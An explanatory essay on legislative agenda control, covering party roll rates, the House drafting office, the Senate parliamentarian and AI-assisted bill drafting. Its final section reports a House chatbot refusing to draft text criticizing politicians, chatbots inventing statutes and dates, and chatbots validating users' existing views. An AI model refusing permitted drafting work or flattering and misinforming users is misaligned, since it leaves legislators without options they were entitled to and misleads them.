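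This is better evidence of party power than the House's roll rates, because shared preferences can't easily explain a change that occurs when the rules change. But it comes from only two states, and legislators may respond to a new rule by introducing different bills. For example, a Colorado Democrat who knew that every bill would get a vote had more reason to write one that could attract a few Republicans.

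### Which rules go with fewer rolls?

Shor and Kistner describe a 2013 study by Sarah Anzia and Molly Jackman that used votes from the 1999–2000 session in all 50 states. Majority parties had lower roll rates in chambers where they chose committee members and where committees could block bills. Majority control of the floor calendar was also associated with lower roll rates.

Jackman (2014) found that majority parties were less successful at keeping bills off the floor when the whole chamber voted to approve committee members, or when members could use discharge petitions to pull particular bills out of committee.

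These results suggest that the offices Cox and McCubbins emphasize are important, and that blocking bills depends on more than one of them. A party gains little from controlling the calendar if committees must report every bill and bills must be taken up in order. In the California Assembly, bills come up in the order they leave committee, so leaders can't hold one back at that stage or move a favorite ahead.

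Comparing different states at one time can mislead because states with strong committees differ from other states in many ways, some of which might affect roll rates. For example, a party that already votes together may find it easier to adopt rules that strengthen its leaders, in which case unity would explain both the rules and the low roll rate. The Colorado comparison largely avoids this problem because the same legislature worked under both sets of rules.

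### Democratic and Republican majorities

Shor and Kistner follow the states over time, which lets them compare different majorities in the same chamber. Their data cover 1,019,956 bills and 687,415 recorded floor votes in all 50 states from 2011 to 2023. On average, 1.2 percent of floor votes rolled the majority party. This average isn't strictly comparable with the figure for Congress because it includes votes on amendments and procedure as well as final passage.

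The average conceals a large difference between the parties.

| Share of votes in state legislatures | Democratic majorities | Republican majorities |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rolled, all floor votes | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Majority rolled on bills that only its own members sponsored | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Majority rolled on bills with sponsors from both parties | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Majority rolled on bills that only the other party sponsored | 1.2% | 5.8% |
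| Measure passed with the majority party's support | About 95% | About 92% |

The gap also appears within states that both parties have controlled, so weaker rules under Republican majorities may not be the whole explanation. In the New Hampshire House, the majority's roll rate was 4.5 percent under Republicans, fell to 0.9 percent when Democrats took over for 2013 and 2014, and rose to 20 percent when Republicans returned. There are exceptions, including Louisiana, Pennsylvania and Arkansas.

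Colorado is one of the most extreme cases. Republican majorities there were rolled more than ten times as often as Democratic ones, although the GAVEL amendment guaranteed bills a vote under both parties. That guarantee evidently doesn't produce many rolls if the majority's members stick together and vote bills down in committee.

Divisions within the party partly explain Republican rolls. More divided Republican majorities were rolled more often, especially in committee, but Shor and Kistner found no such relationship among Democrats. The Republicans who helped to roll their own party were mostly its more liberal members, as we would expect, but the most conservative third also did so on 0.4 percent of votes. That is harder to explain with a single liberal-to-conservative scale, because a bill that appeals to Democrats and to the most conservative Republicans ought to appeal to the Republicans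 between them too.

These findings fit neither theory of party power well. Cox and McCubbins's theory predicts a roll rate of zero whichever party is in charge, though they developed it for the US House in a less polarized period. Conditional party government predicts fewer rolls as the parties move apart, because members then have more reason to strengthen their leaders. Shor and Kistner found that majorities had more rolls as their legislature became more polarized, although they also passed more of the measures they favored.

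Shor and Kistner found that, in both parties, small majorities are rolled more often than large ones. Krehbiel's account explains this better, because if preferences alone decide votes, the minority needs fewer defectors to beat a small majority. But the pattern doesn't rule out agenda control, and preferences alone don't obviously explain why Republican majorities are rolled so much more often than Democratic ones.

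Patterson and Schwartz's warning also applies to the states. Republicans may suffer more rolls because their leaders are more willing to let a bill pass with Democratic votes, so more rolls don't necessarily mean weaker control. Shor and Kistner find the same gap between the parties in committee votes as on the floor, so leaders' control of the floor schedule can't be the only cause. They conclude that existing theories don't explain the gap.

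### Does blocking help a party win elections?

In Cox and McCubbins's theory, members let party leaders control the schedule because it helps them get reelected. But a party can damage its reputation by refusing to act. If owners pay 65 percent of inspection costs and most voters want them to pay 50, the minority party can campaign on the majority's refusal to hold a vote.

*The Electoral Costs of Party Agenda Setting* (Richman, 2015) examines this risk. Part of the study is about the "Hastert rule", named for former Speaker Dennis Hastert, who advocated bringing up only bills that most of the majority party supports. In the dam example, a party that always followed this rule would protect every law between 50 and 70.

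Richman finds that blocking bills makes the majority party more likely to lose House elections. A party that wants to keep its majority should therefore let some bills pass against the wishes of most of its members, so its roll rate should sometimes be above zero. How much a party can safely block depends on whether voters trust it more than its opponents on the issue, how far apart the parties are, and where existing laws stand. Richman also finds that policy is most likely to change on the issues that are riskiest to block, which suggests that leaders see the danger and give way.

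The Speaker may therefore allow a roll in order to protect the party's majority. On Cox and McCubbins's account, the same goal leads the Speaker to block bills. The range from 50 to 70 is then the set of laws the party would like to protect, though it may choose to defend only some of them.

Fortunato and Monroe (2018), in *Agenda Control and Electoral Success in the US House*, used 7,289 House races to test whether the majority party's candidates did better when the party had been more successful in final-passage votes. The majority's roll rate had no clear effect in either direction on its candidates' share of the vote. Fortunato and Monroe also tried many other versions of the analysis, and fewer than one in a thousand came close to showing that rolls hurt the majority's candidates.

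This is a problem for cartel theory, since members have less reason to give up control of the schedule if rolls don't hurt them at the polls. It is less of a problem for Richman. Fortunato and Monroe count a bill as blocked when the majority party opposes it and the House votes it down. Their data leave out bills that the Speaker never schedules, along with any anger those bills cause among voters. The majority also wins so many of the votes it holds that an election study has little variation between Congresses to work with.

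Party leaders seem to respond to the electoral climate when choosing which bills to pass. *Congressional Approval and Party Brands in the U.S. Congress*, which draws on nearly thirty years of surveys, finds that approval of Congress falls in the short term as votes on passage become more partisan. Minority-party support for bills improves approval, though with diminishing returns. The House passes more partisan bills when the majority party is electorally strong and can presumably better withstand the drop in approval.

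### Bills with no vote to count

The typical bill in Shor and Kistner's data never got a vote of any kind, so roll rates leave it out. Thieme used the positions of lobbying groups to study such bills. Another way is to predict how members would have voted. American University's *SPA Professor Examines Agenda Control in House and Senate* reports that a political scientist there did this for such bills in Congress, using a method that had predicted actual votes well. In both chambers, a bill the majority party would have disliked was very unlikely to reach the floor. A bill the majority would have liked had a much better chance in the House than in the Senate.

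This is close to what Cox and McCubbins predict, and it doesn't depend on roll rates. It does assume that a method that works for bills that got a vote also works for those that didn't. Leaders choose which bills reach the floor, so the two groups may differ in ways that the predictions miss. Even accurate predictions wouldn't show that leaders held a bill back because their party disliked it, rather than for lack of time.

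Other evidence suggests that the majority party doesn't choose the agenda alone. *Minority Party Capacity in Congress* finds that bills are more likely to reach the House floor, and to become law, when they deal with issues on which the minority has more capacity to exert influence. Such influence wouldn't show up as a roll if majority leaders negotiated a bill that most of their own party could support.

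All these methods start with introduced bills. A moderate who expects the Speaker to block a proposal may never have it drafted, and a minority-party member may request a milder bill than they want. This should happen more often when leaders are more predictable, leaving fewer blocked bills to count.

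## The influence of the people who write the text

Lawyers draft some bills that legislators never introduce. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel prepared 30,494 bills in the 118th Congress (2023–24), while members introduced only 10,564, according to Burke's *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (2025), testimony to a House appropriations subcommittee.

Members decide whether to introduce a draft, so the lawyers did not block the 20,000 that were never introduced. Some were probably alternatives to one another, and some sponsors must have lost interest. But the lawyers influence what a bill contains and when it is ready, although they are unelected and have no vote.

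### From request to draft

Suppose the representative's aide emails the office asking for a bill that requires five dam inspections every ten years. The request goes to lawyers who specialize in that area of law. In 2019, the office had 16 subject teams, and often only one to three lawyers were competent to work on a given topic, according to *Statement of E. Wade Ballou, Jr., Legislative Counsel* (Ballou, 2019).

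The request then joins a queue. The lawyers usually handle conference requests first, then floor amendments, then committee projects, and finally individual members' bills, which they take in the order they arrived. The office's governing statute only lists these kinds of work, but the office treats the list as a ranking.

When a lawyer gets to the request, one sentence from the aide isn't enough to write a law from. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026) lists questions that a client should settle first. For the dam bill they would include:

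- Does the requirement cover every dam, and owners that are companies as well as individuals?
- Which federal agency will be responsible, or will it be the states?
- What happens to an owner who skips an inspection, and is the penalty civil or criminal?
- When does the requirement start, and does an inspection from last month count?
- Should the bill amend an existing law or stand alone?

The lawyer writes a draft from the answers, and the aide sends back changes. In 2017 and 2018 the office produced 92,260 versions of 25,484 bills, an average of between three and four per bill.

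### What the lawyers owe their clients

The office's governing statute requires it to be impartial on policy questions. It can't argue for or against a bill unless the Speaker or a committee asks it to comment on a proposal that directly affects the office itself. The office also refuses to write letters or memos that defend a client's bill.

Members have an attorney-client relationship with the office. In an older description of its work, the House Office of the Legislative Counsel promises not to reveal even that a member has made a request, unless the member agrees. This confidentiality lets one lawyer work for opponents. A lawyer who drafted a committee's bill routinely goes on to draft floor amendments for members on all sides of it. But only the member who requested a bill can compare what they asked for with what they got, and outsiders cannot check whether the lawyers serve everyone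 equally well.

The Speaker appoints the Legislative Counsel, who heads the office, and can dismiss that person at will, though the statute requires the choice to be nonpartisan. With the Speaker's approval, the Legislative Counsel can also set "reasonable restrictions" on the share of the office's resources that goes to any one member. This power could be misused to slow down a troublesome member. But any limits were loose in 2018, when the office produced an average of 21 drafts for each member it served, and 146, 141 and 120 for the three heaviest users.

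### More lawyers, less experience

Burke's and Ballou's figures show how the office has changed.

| | 115th Congress (2017–18) | 118th Congress (2023–24) |
|---|---|---|
| Bills the office prepared | 25,484 | 30,494 |
| Bills members introduced | 7,401 | 10,564 |
| Amendments the office prepared | 15,776 | 21,484 |
| Lawyers in the second year | 47 | 68 |
| Their average experience | 15.5 years | 11.4 years |

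The number of bills and amendments per lawyer fell by about 13 percent, but the work didn't necessarily get easier. Some drafts are mostly formatting, while others take a team months, and a new lawyer adds little at first. Ballou's 2024 testimony describes a two-year apprenticeship, typically with two senior lawyers training each new one. In 2019 Ballou estimated that general competence takes about seven years. Hiring therefore takes time away from the best drafters, which Burke calls a "training bottleneck".

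By April 2025 the office had 73 lawyers, 56 percent of whom had served less than ten years. Burke also reported that requests in the first 60 days of the new Congress were 72 percent higher than two years earlier. The increase over the first 13 months was only 5.7 percent, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*, so much of the early surge may have come from members making their requests earlier.

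The office saves some time by not reviewing everything. It recently set up a "formatting only" track for clients who already have their own text, which it puts into the proper style without legal review. Ballou described similar work in 2019, often done by paralegals, for members who were in a hurry or didn't want a review. Ballou warned that when a skilled drafter hasn't worked on a bill, there is no assurance that it will do what its sponsor wants, that anyone can enforce it, or that it gives authority to the right agency.

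This track makes it easier for a member to turn down the lawyers' advice. A bill can also have the office's usual format even though none of the office's lawyers has checked its contents.

### Influence without a vote

The office comes closest to acting as a gatekeeper when it delays a draft. The dam bill can't get a hearing without a finished text. But the lawyers don't decide which bills to delay based on what the bills would do. They give priority to conferees, committees and floor business, which mostly helps people who already have agenda power.

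A member might not know where a drafting request stands in the queue. The House Clerk and the drafting office have suggested a portal where members' offices could check, according to *Congressional Data Task Force Recap March 20 2026*. In Montana, the drafting queue is openly part of the legislature's agenda. The Montana Legislative Services Division (2025) limits how many drafts each legislator can request, and each leader of the two chambers can ask it to prioritize ten drafts.

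A lawyer can also advise that something can't be done. If the representative wants state inspectors to do the work, the lawyer would point out that the Supreme Court doesn't allow Congress to order state officials to run a federal program, though Congress can offer money to states that agree. That law is settled, and it helps the representative to hear about it early. On less settled questions, a cautious lawyer may discourage a proposal that a court would have upheld, and an aide without legal training may not know how uncertain the law is. The representative can still ask the Congressional Research Service's lawyers for a second opinion, or insist on the proposal. The statute requires the office to draft for any member who asks, with no exception for bills its lawyers think unwise.

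A definition can change a bill's effect more than its headline number does. Suppose a bill raises inspections of private dams from two to five every ten years, and 600 of the 1,000 private dams are less than 25 feet high. If the draft defines a dam as a barrier of at least 25 feet, those 600 stay at two inspections, and the average rises to 3.2 instead of 5. Members might spend the whole debate on whether the number should be five or seven, though the definition matters more.

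A bill can pick up such a definition by accident. According to the office's drafting guide, when a bill adds a provision to an existing statute, that statute's definitions apply to the new provision. If the lawyer puts the inspection rule into a dam safety law that covers only tall dams, the rule will leave out short ones unless someone notices.

Small words can also change what a law does. An agency that "shall" fine an owner must do so, while one that "may" fine the owner can choose not to. If a law says "dam" *means* three kinds of structure, it covers only those three, but if it says "dam" *includes* them, it may cover others.

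An aide who drafts a bill also affects the law through what the text leaves out. A federal law takes effect on the day it is enacted unless it gives another date. If a law requires the government to do something and sets no spending limit, it implicitly authorizes Congress to provide an unlimited amount of money for that work, though Congress must still appropriate the money separately.

The hardest choices to trace are those that fill a gap the client didn't notice. If the aide never said whether recent inspections count, a lawyer with enough time will ask. A lawyer in a hurry may pick a sensible answer, and the aide may then read it without realizing there was a choice. If the lawyer misses the gap too, an agency or a court will have to fill it later. Burke told the subcommittee that the workload leaves too little time for collaborative drafting sessions, where such questions would normally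 come up.

Asking the aide who should do the inspections is also a form of influence, since the aide may never have considered the question, but the aide gets to answer it.

Drafting can affect which committee chair can block the bill. Ballou noted that a rushed draft can't guarantee referral to the sponsor's preferred committee. For example, if the dam bill helped owners through a tax credit rather than a grant, the Ways and Means Committee could claim jurisdiction over it. A lawyer who knows the committees' jurisdictions can help a member avoid a hostile chair.

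### What drafters have told researchers

All this shows how a drafter could change the law, but not how often it happens. Most of the research consists of interviews with drafters.

For *The Politics of Legislative Drafting*, Nourse and Schacter (2002) interviewed sixteen staff lawyers on the Senate Judiciary Committee. They found that staff, lobbyists and professional drafters wrote the text, rather than the senators, and that the process varied widely from bill to bill. The staff generally valued clear language, but sometimes left a point vague because the senators couldn't agree on anything more precise.

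That sample was small and came from a committee full of lawyers. In *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, Gluck and Bressman (2013) questioned a much larger group of 137 congressional counsels from both parties and both chambers. Their survey had 171 questions, according to the online legal journal Jotwell, mostly about whether drafters know and use the rules courts apply when interpreting statutes.

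The counsels repeatedly raised influences that the researchers had not expected to be so important. In a second article on the same survey, Bressman and Gluck report that the committee system, the staff and the legislative process shape the details of drafting more than the courts' rules do. Nonpartisan professional staff were central to writing the text. Respondents also mentioned other drafters, including lobbyists, agencies, individual constituents (named by 9 percent) and academics (also 9 percent).

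A partisan committee aide may settle the policy in a memo, and a nonpartisan lawyer may then write the text that a court will read. If the aide checks a summary instead of the text, perhaps no one on the committee will review the lawyer's choices.

Shobe (2014) describes the influence of the legislative counsel's offices as growing. Cross and Gluck (2020), in *The Congressional Bureaucracy*, group these offices with other nonpartisan bodies that shape legislation, such as the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills will cost. A drafter in this system rarely decides the final text alone. For instance, an unwelcome cost estimate can lead a sponsor to change it.

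British drafters work for the government rather than for individual legislators. A department's lawyers send written instructions to parliamentary counsel, who turn them into a bill. Edward Page's *Their Word Is Law* (2009) treats this work as a creative kind of policy analysis. Counsel test the instructions, find problems in them and suggest solutions, so the policy can change while they write. Ministers can reject the suggestions. Because the government controls most of the Commons' timetable, a drafting choice that ministers accept has a good chance of becoming law, whereas a lawyer in the US House may make the same sort of choice in a bill that never gets a hearing.

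These studies establish that people without votes write much of the law, but they don't measure how much difference this makes to policy. Drafters may exaggerate their importance, or play it down because their job is to be neutral. A better test would compare what clients first asked for with what they introduced, and find out who suggested each change, though confidentiality makes that difficult.

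### The aide who answers the questions

The lawyer sends questions about the dam bill to an aide, who may answer without consulting the representative. If the aide misjudges what people in the district want, even an impartial lawyer will write that mistake into the bill.

In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes asked about 100 senior congressional aides to estimate how many of their constituents supported particular policies, including background checks for gun buyers and a higher minimum wage. The aides' answers were often far from the estimates produced by large opinion surveys. Their guesses leaned toward their own opinions, and aides who relied more on business and conservative groups for information guessed less accurately.

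Only about a tenth of the aides contacted for the study took part, so the size of their errors may not be typical. The study also measured aides' beliefs rather than the content of bills, and a representative may know the district better than the staff do. But the study gives some reason to worry about choices that an aide makes alone, especially those that seem too technical to pass on to the representative.

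### Can the client say no?

A representative who dislikes the office's draft can demand changes, write another one or get one from someone else. Even the dam bill's delay lasts only as long as the representative is willing to wait. For most bills, then, the office provides a service and doesn't act as a gatekeeper. By contrast, if a committee chair ignores a bill, its sponsor can't just take it to another chair with the same jurisdiction.

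Amendments are a partial exception. The Congressional Research Service notes that the House Rules Committee's guidelines tell members to seek the office's help with amendments that they want a special rule to allow. But the lawyers may have the least time to help at this stage, and so the least chance to influence the content. Ballou said in 2019 that deadlines for the Rules Committee and the floor often made a proper review very difficult, and that the office could then at best format the text.

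The right to refuse a draft is also less useful to a client who can't tell which provisions to refuse. A representative who asked for five inspections can easily reject a bill that requires seven, but may not notice a definition that excludes most dams. The office's influence here is a weak form of proposal power, because its lawyers can affect a bill's content but can't get it a vote or stop anyone from amending it. They also have to follow the client's known wishes, so most of their discretion is over questions the client hasn't addressed.

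Experienced staff make it easier to refuse because they know what to look for and whom else to ask. Offices without such staff depend more on the lawyers or on outsiders.

### Bills that arrive already written

State legislators often have few staff and hold other jobs, so a finished bill is valuable to them. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an organization of businesses and mostly conservative state legislators, supplies model bills that a legislator can introduce with few changes. In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), Hertel-Fernandez used leaked ALEC documents to study which legislators relied on these bills, and found that those with fewer resources to develop their own policies were more likely to use them.

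Model bills are common. A 2019 investigation by USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity found that, over eight years, state legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model legislation, and more than 2,100 of them became law.

ALEC can't block anything, and a legislator who agrees with its bill gains by not having to write one. Many legislators who use its bills are conservatives who might have supported a similar policy anyway, so the copied text doesn't prove that ALEC changed their minds. But ALEC can change which of several acceptable policies they introduce. If a legislator would be equally happy with inspections by owners or by the state, and an owners' association supplies a good bill for owner inspections, a bill for state inspections may never get written.

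Unlike a nonpartisan lawyer, a model bill's author has no duty to find out what the legislator wants. The author already has a policy in mind and is looking for someone to introduce the bill.

In Congress, a member can take an outside group's draft to the Office of the Legislative Counsel for review. Ballou said this review often takes twice as long as writing a bill from scratch, because the lawyers must first work out what policy the text contains. The office has begun to see the same problem with AI-written drafts. A member who wants to avoid the wait can ask for formatting only, but then the outside group's definitions and defaults go into the bill without a legal check.

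### The Senate parliamentarian

The Senate's parliamentarian is also a nonpartisan adviser, but senators can't turn to a different one. The parliamentarian's advice matters most in budget reconciliation, a procedure that limits debate so that certain bills can pass with a simple majority. The Byrd rule, named for Senator Robert Byrd, bars provisions from these bills if they have no effect on the budget, or only an effect that is merely incidental to some other purpose.

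Before such a bill reaches the floor, staff from both parties argue over individual provisions in front of the parliamentarian. Sponsors usually rewrite or drop any that fail. If they leave one in, any senator can object, and the presiding officer normally follows the parliamentarian's advice in ruling on it. Keeping the provision then takes 60 votes, which a majority of 53 can't reach without winning over opponents.

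A provision that the parliamentarian advises against may have lacked the votes to pass anyway, though. In 2021 the parliamentarian advised that a $15 minimum wage didn't qualify for reconciliation. Senator Bernie Sanders forced a vote on keeping it anyway and lost by 42 to 58, with eight members of the Democratic caucus against. Some of the eight may have objected to setting aside the rule rather than to the higher wage, but the vote gives little reason to think that a majority wanted the provision.

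The rule also affects what people draft, and the parliamentarian never sees the proposals they leave out to comply with it. In January 2026 the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, presented a plan for spending and tax cuts that it had prepared with an AI tool for writing legislation that complies with the rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use 'Byrd Bot' AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026).

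A determined majority can get around the parliamentarian. In 2025, Senate Republicans wanted to count an extension of expiring tax cuts as costing nothing. They relied on the Budget Committee's chair to approve this method instead of seeking the parliamentarian's ruling, and the Senate backed the chair 53 to 47. Senate leaders can also replace the parliamentarian, as Republicans did in 2001 after disputes over budget rulings.

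Majorities seldom go this far, perhaps because they expect to need the same protection when they are in the minority. That restraint gives the parliamentarian more power than the House's drafting lawyers have. A representative who doesn't like a lawyer's advice can introduce the bill anyway, but a senator whose provision fails the Byrd rule needs 60 votes or colleagues willing to break with the Senate's usual practice.

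## How AI is used to draft law, and how options drop out

An aide who wants a bill on dams can now get a first draft from a chatbot in minutes instead of waiting for the House's lawyers. Four congressional staffers who help draft legislation told Politico that AI use was becoming routine in the House, according to an August 2026 account in The Next Web. Outside groups also write legislative text with chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Nobody knows how many bills this affects, partly because staff who use AI tend not to talk about it.

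### Chatbots in congressional offices

McQue reports in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that Representative Ted Lieu had ChatGPT write a resolution about AI in 2023 and called it the first federal legislation of its kind. Both chambers now let members and staff use several chatbots for official work. The House bought 6,000 licenses for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and offices were using roughly half of them by August 2026, according to *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a Washington Post story published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. One Republican aide told the Post that he writes amendments to spending bills with Copilot. His subcommittee also used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing, and the choice of witnesses can affect which policies members hear about before anyone drafts a bill.

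House guidance bars staff from using AI to finalize legislation, so a person has to finish a chatbot's draft but doesn't have to check what it left out. Most of the staff the Post interviewed said they didn't know the rules, and nobody could name a case in which either chamber had disciplined someone for breaking them.

Outsiders usually can't tell when an office has used AI. In June 2026, Representative Anna Paulina Luna drew criticism over an amendment to the annual defense bill because the first line of its public summary contained a time stamp and the words "Claude responded". Luna said AI had not written the amendment itself. If a staffer had deleted that line, probably nobody would have noticed that AI wrote the summary.

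As of August 2026, Politico had found no entirely AI-written bill that either chamber had voted on. But an AI drafter can influence a bill by writing only part of it, such as the definition of a dam.

### More work for the House's lawyers

Many of these drafts reach the House Office of the Legislative Counsel. A person who has advised the office on the technology told Politico that its lawyers spend more time fixing AI-drafted legislation than they would need to write it themselves. Burke, the head of the office, wrote in testimony in March 2026 that "we are bracing for AI to expand our workload". Burke added that text from outside the office often takes much longer to review, whether a person or a computer wrote it.

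Requests have risen only slightly in the current Congress, and the office has grown to 78 lawyers. If AI is straining the office, the more likely cause is the extra time each AI draft takes, which the number of requests doesn't measure.

The mistakes people described to Politico are small but can change what a law does. Ballou, who led the office until 2024, said AI has trouble telling whether a bill should offer a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. Others mentioned wrong references to existing statutes, and definitions of "state" that leave out Washington, DC and tribal nations.

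These reports describe the tools that staff were using in mid-2026, mainly general-purpose chatbots. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, and other software can catch some of them. The House's Comparative Print Suite, for example, shows how a bill would change existing law and returns an error when it can't reliably place a change. But a program that checks references can only check what is in the text, so it won't alert an aide to a missing option, such as having state inspectors do the work instead of dam owners.

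### State legislators with few staff

AI drafters are most useful to legislators who have little staff help. South Dakota has the smallest legislative staff of any state, and its legislators have no full-time aides. *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern* (Hult, 2026) describes how some of them used AI in that year's session. Representative Kent Roe uses Grok, xAI's chatbot, to refine all his drafts. With Roe's help, Representative John Hughes used Grok to fit a bill about a new class of taxable property into the state's tax system. Hughes, a lawyer who doesn't specialize in property tax, told a committee that the result was astounding, but the committee rejected the bill.

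Another South Dakota representative, Scott Odenbach, has asked Grok to write first drafts of bills but couldn't remember which bills. Other people are unlikely to find out which bills began with a chatbot if the sponsor can't say.

As a safeguard, legal experts at the state's Legislative Research Council review every proposal before it joins the list of bills. John McCullough, who heads the council, describes its job as keeping the law consistent, which is different from looking for policies the sponsor never considered.

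AI can also add options. Monique Priestley, a Vermont representative, told McQue that she had used chatbots to study how other states protect the data they hold. She found a California law she hadn't been looking for, contacted a digital rights group, and then introduced a bill based on that law. According to The Economist (2026), Priestley also uses AI to check lobbyists' statements during committee hearings and has caught some of them lying. Without AI, a legislator who has no staff might have had to take the lobbyists' word.

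A California lawmaker has proposed a constitutional amendment to keep AI tools from drafting legislation, according to WCBE's *AI is not the 4th branch of government* (2026).

### Tools for budget bills and regulations

Some AI drafters, such as the Republican Study Committee's "Byrd Bot" for budget reconciliation bills, have a narrower job. House Republicans had lost several priorities from the 2025 tax and spending law because the Senate parliamentarian advised that these provisions broke the Byrd rule. In a summary of its January 2026 plan, which proposed $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts, the group said the tool would help to "preempt Democrat challenges", Bloomberg Government reported. Many Republicans in Congress doubted at the time that they could pass a second reconciliation bill.

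Executive bodies also use AI on regulations. In July 2025 Glenn Youngkin, then governor of Virginia, ordered all state agencies to use software from Vulcan Technologies to look for ways to cut regulation by a third. Youngkin left office in January 2026, and his successor can change the order. The software's main task was to review existing rules, so a rule it failed to flag would probably stay as it was.

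McQue also cites reports that the US Department of Transportation plans to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Legislators can't amend a draft regulation as they would a bill, but federal agencies generally have to consider comments from the public, who can point out a missing option. Ryan Calo, a law professor, worries that AI-written comments could overwhelm this process and that agencies might start to ignore real ones.

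The United Arab Emirates has announced a broader plan to use AI to help write and update its laws, and its cabinet approved an office for this work in April 2025.

### When the chatbot refuses

With any of these tools, an option can disappear before the legislature sees the bill. An omission is an option that the user would have wanted to consider but that the AI drafter left out. Options the user would have rejected at once don't count.

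A refusal is the easiest kind of omission to notice. Suppose a dam has failed, and a representative wants a resolution condemning the governor for ignoring the inspectors' warnings. The House's version of Copilot declines to write text that criticizes politicians or parties, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The refusal a staffer shared with the Post mentioned tweets, but its wording would also cover the resolution.

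If the chatbot refused, the aide would know at once and could write the draft by hand or try another chatbot. For an office with experienced staff, a refusal is more of a nuisance than a barrier, but it might make a legislator who depends on one tool drop the idea. It would be worse if the chatbot wrote a mild resolution about dam safety without mentioning that it had left out the criticism.

One reported response can't show how often chatbots refuse to draft bills. Most bills don't criticize anyone by name, so a restriction on such criticism should rarely affect them.

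### When the chatbot gets the law wrong

Say that the aide does think of state inspectors and asks whether the bill could use them. The chatbot wrongly replies that the Constitution doesn't allow it. Congress could pay states that agree to do the work. The aide drops a workable option, believing it is unconstitutional.

McCullough had a similar experience in South Dakota. A chatbot answered a question by citing a state law that didn't exist. When McCullough objected, the chatbot attributed the law to North Dakota, where it didn't exist either. McCullough runs an office of legal experts and knew to check. A part-time legislator might have given up on a bill because of an invented statute.

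The Byrd Bot could produce the same kind of mistake. If it wrongly warns against a provision, Republican staff may drop the provision before the parliamentarian hears the case for it. The existing procedure is better at catching false approvals, because Democrats will challenge them and the parliamentarian can correct the error.

The closest experiment to this problem is Lucau and Voicu's *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026). They asked six AI models to write the most likely official justification for each of 15 real bills proposing changes to Romanian law. Each model tried every bill five times, which produced 450 answers. Another AI model then scored each answer from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the real justification.

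| Model | Overall closeness to the official justification | Coverage of its arguments | Accuracy on specific facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 4.63 | 4.64 | 4.40 |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.63 | 4.37 | 4.25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.64 | 4.45 | 4.09 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.00 | 4.03 | 3.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.75 | 3.89 | 3.75 |

The three best models came close to the official reasoning, but every model scored lower on specific facts than on arguments. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the widest gap, since it often found the right kind of argument but supported it with invented article numbers or wrong dates. The models did well on standard tasks, such as writing a European Union directive into Romanian law. On politically unusual proposals, they gave plausible reasons with no basis in the record. An aide would probably find these mistakes harder to spot than nonsense.

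This study tested explanations of bills rather than drafts. It covered only 15 proposals, and the AI judge may miss some of the same things the models miss, as Lucau and Voicu acknowledge. Stronger models have also appeared since. The study is further limited in detecting omissions because it compared the models' answers with the official justification. If the Romanian sponsors overlooked a better policy, a model that overlooked it too would lose no points.

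In a larger test, the Congressional Research Service, which writes summaries of bills, used six models to summarize about 1,000 bills over two years. The vast majority of the summaries fell short of its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop. Some of them must come from older models, and summarizing a bill is a different task from advising on what it could contain. Still, an aide who relies on a faulty summary of an existing law could easily conclude that a new bill is unnecessary or impossible.

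### When an option never comes up

In the original dam example, neither the chatbot's draft nor the aide mentioned state inspectors. The aide had no refusal to notice and no false statement to check.

One reason options drop out is that language models produce text by predicting what is likely to come next, based on their training data. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models in policymaking*, point out that whatever is absent from the training data will be largely absent from the output, and that common phrases and ideas will appear more often. They base this on how the models work and did not test it on bills.

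A model may also be able to produce an option but rarely include it in its drafts. Suppose a chatbot includes state inspectors in one of every 20 drafts of the dam bill. An aide who asks once has a 95 percent chance of not seeing the option. An aide who asks ten separate times still has a 60 percent chance of never seeing it (0.95 to the tenth power). With 100 drafts the chance falls to less than 1 percent, but few aides will read that many.

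Repeating the question can even hide options if the user dismisses answers that differ from the rest. Roe, the South Dakota representative, repeats a question about ten times and trusts the result if nine of the answers are similar. This is a sensible way to catch random mistakes, but if nine drafts rely on owners and the tenth uses state inspectors, the tenth looks like the error. A legislator looking for missing options should pay the most attention to the answer that differs.

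It would often be simpler to ask the chatbot for other ways to get dams inspected. A capable model might well list state inspectors and several ideas the aide had never heard of. Whether an option is left out therefore depends partly on what the aide asks. Priestley told McQue that chatbots tend to validate users' opinions and that legislators are often trying to build a case for something they already support. An aide who asks for the best arguments for owner inspections will probably get those and little about the alternatives.

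Researchers have begun to measure what AI-written political text covers. For one part of the doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) built AI versions of Swiss lawmakers from their legislative records. The AI lawmakers from each party then discussed a topic and produced a joint statement. The study compared these statements with the parties' official communications to see which captured more of their members' views. The same approach could work for bills. A researcher could collect the dam policies that legislators have supported and count how many appear in an AI draft.

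In another part of the thesis, volunteers in Brazil chose between pairs of proposals drawn from 67 policies of the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. Six models were trained on some of these choices and then used to predict others. They did better than a rule that assumed people would always prefer the policies of the candidate on their side. So AI can pick up preferences that cut across party lines, at least when it has data on what particular people want. A chatbot told only to "write a dam safety bill" doesn't have that data.

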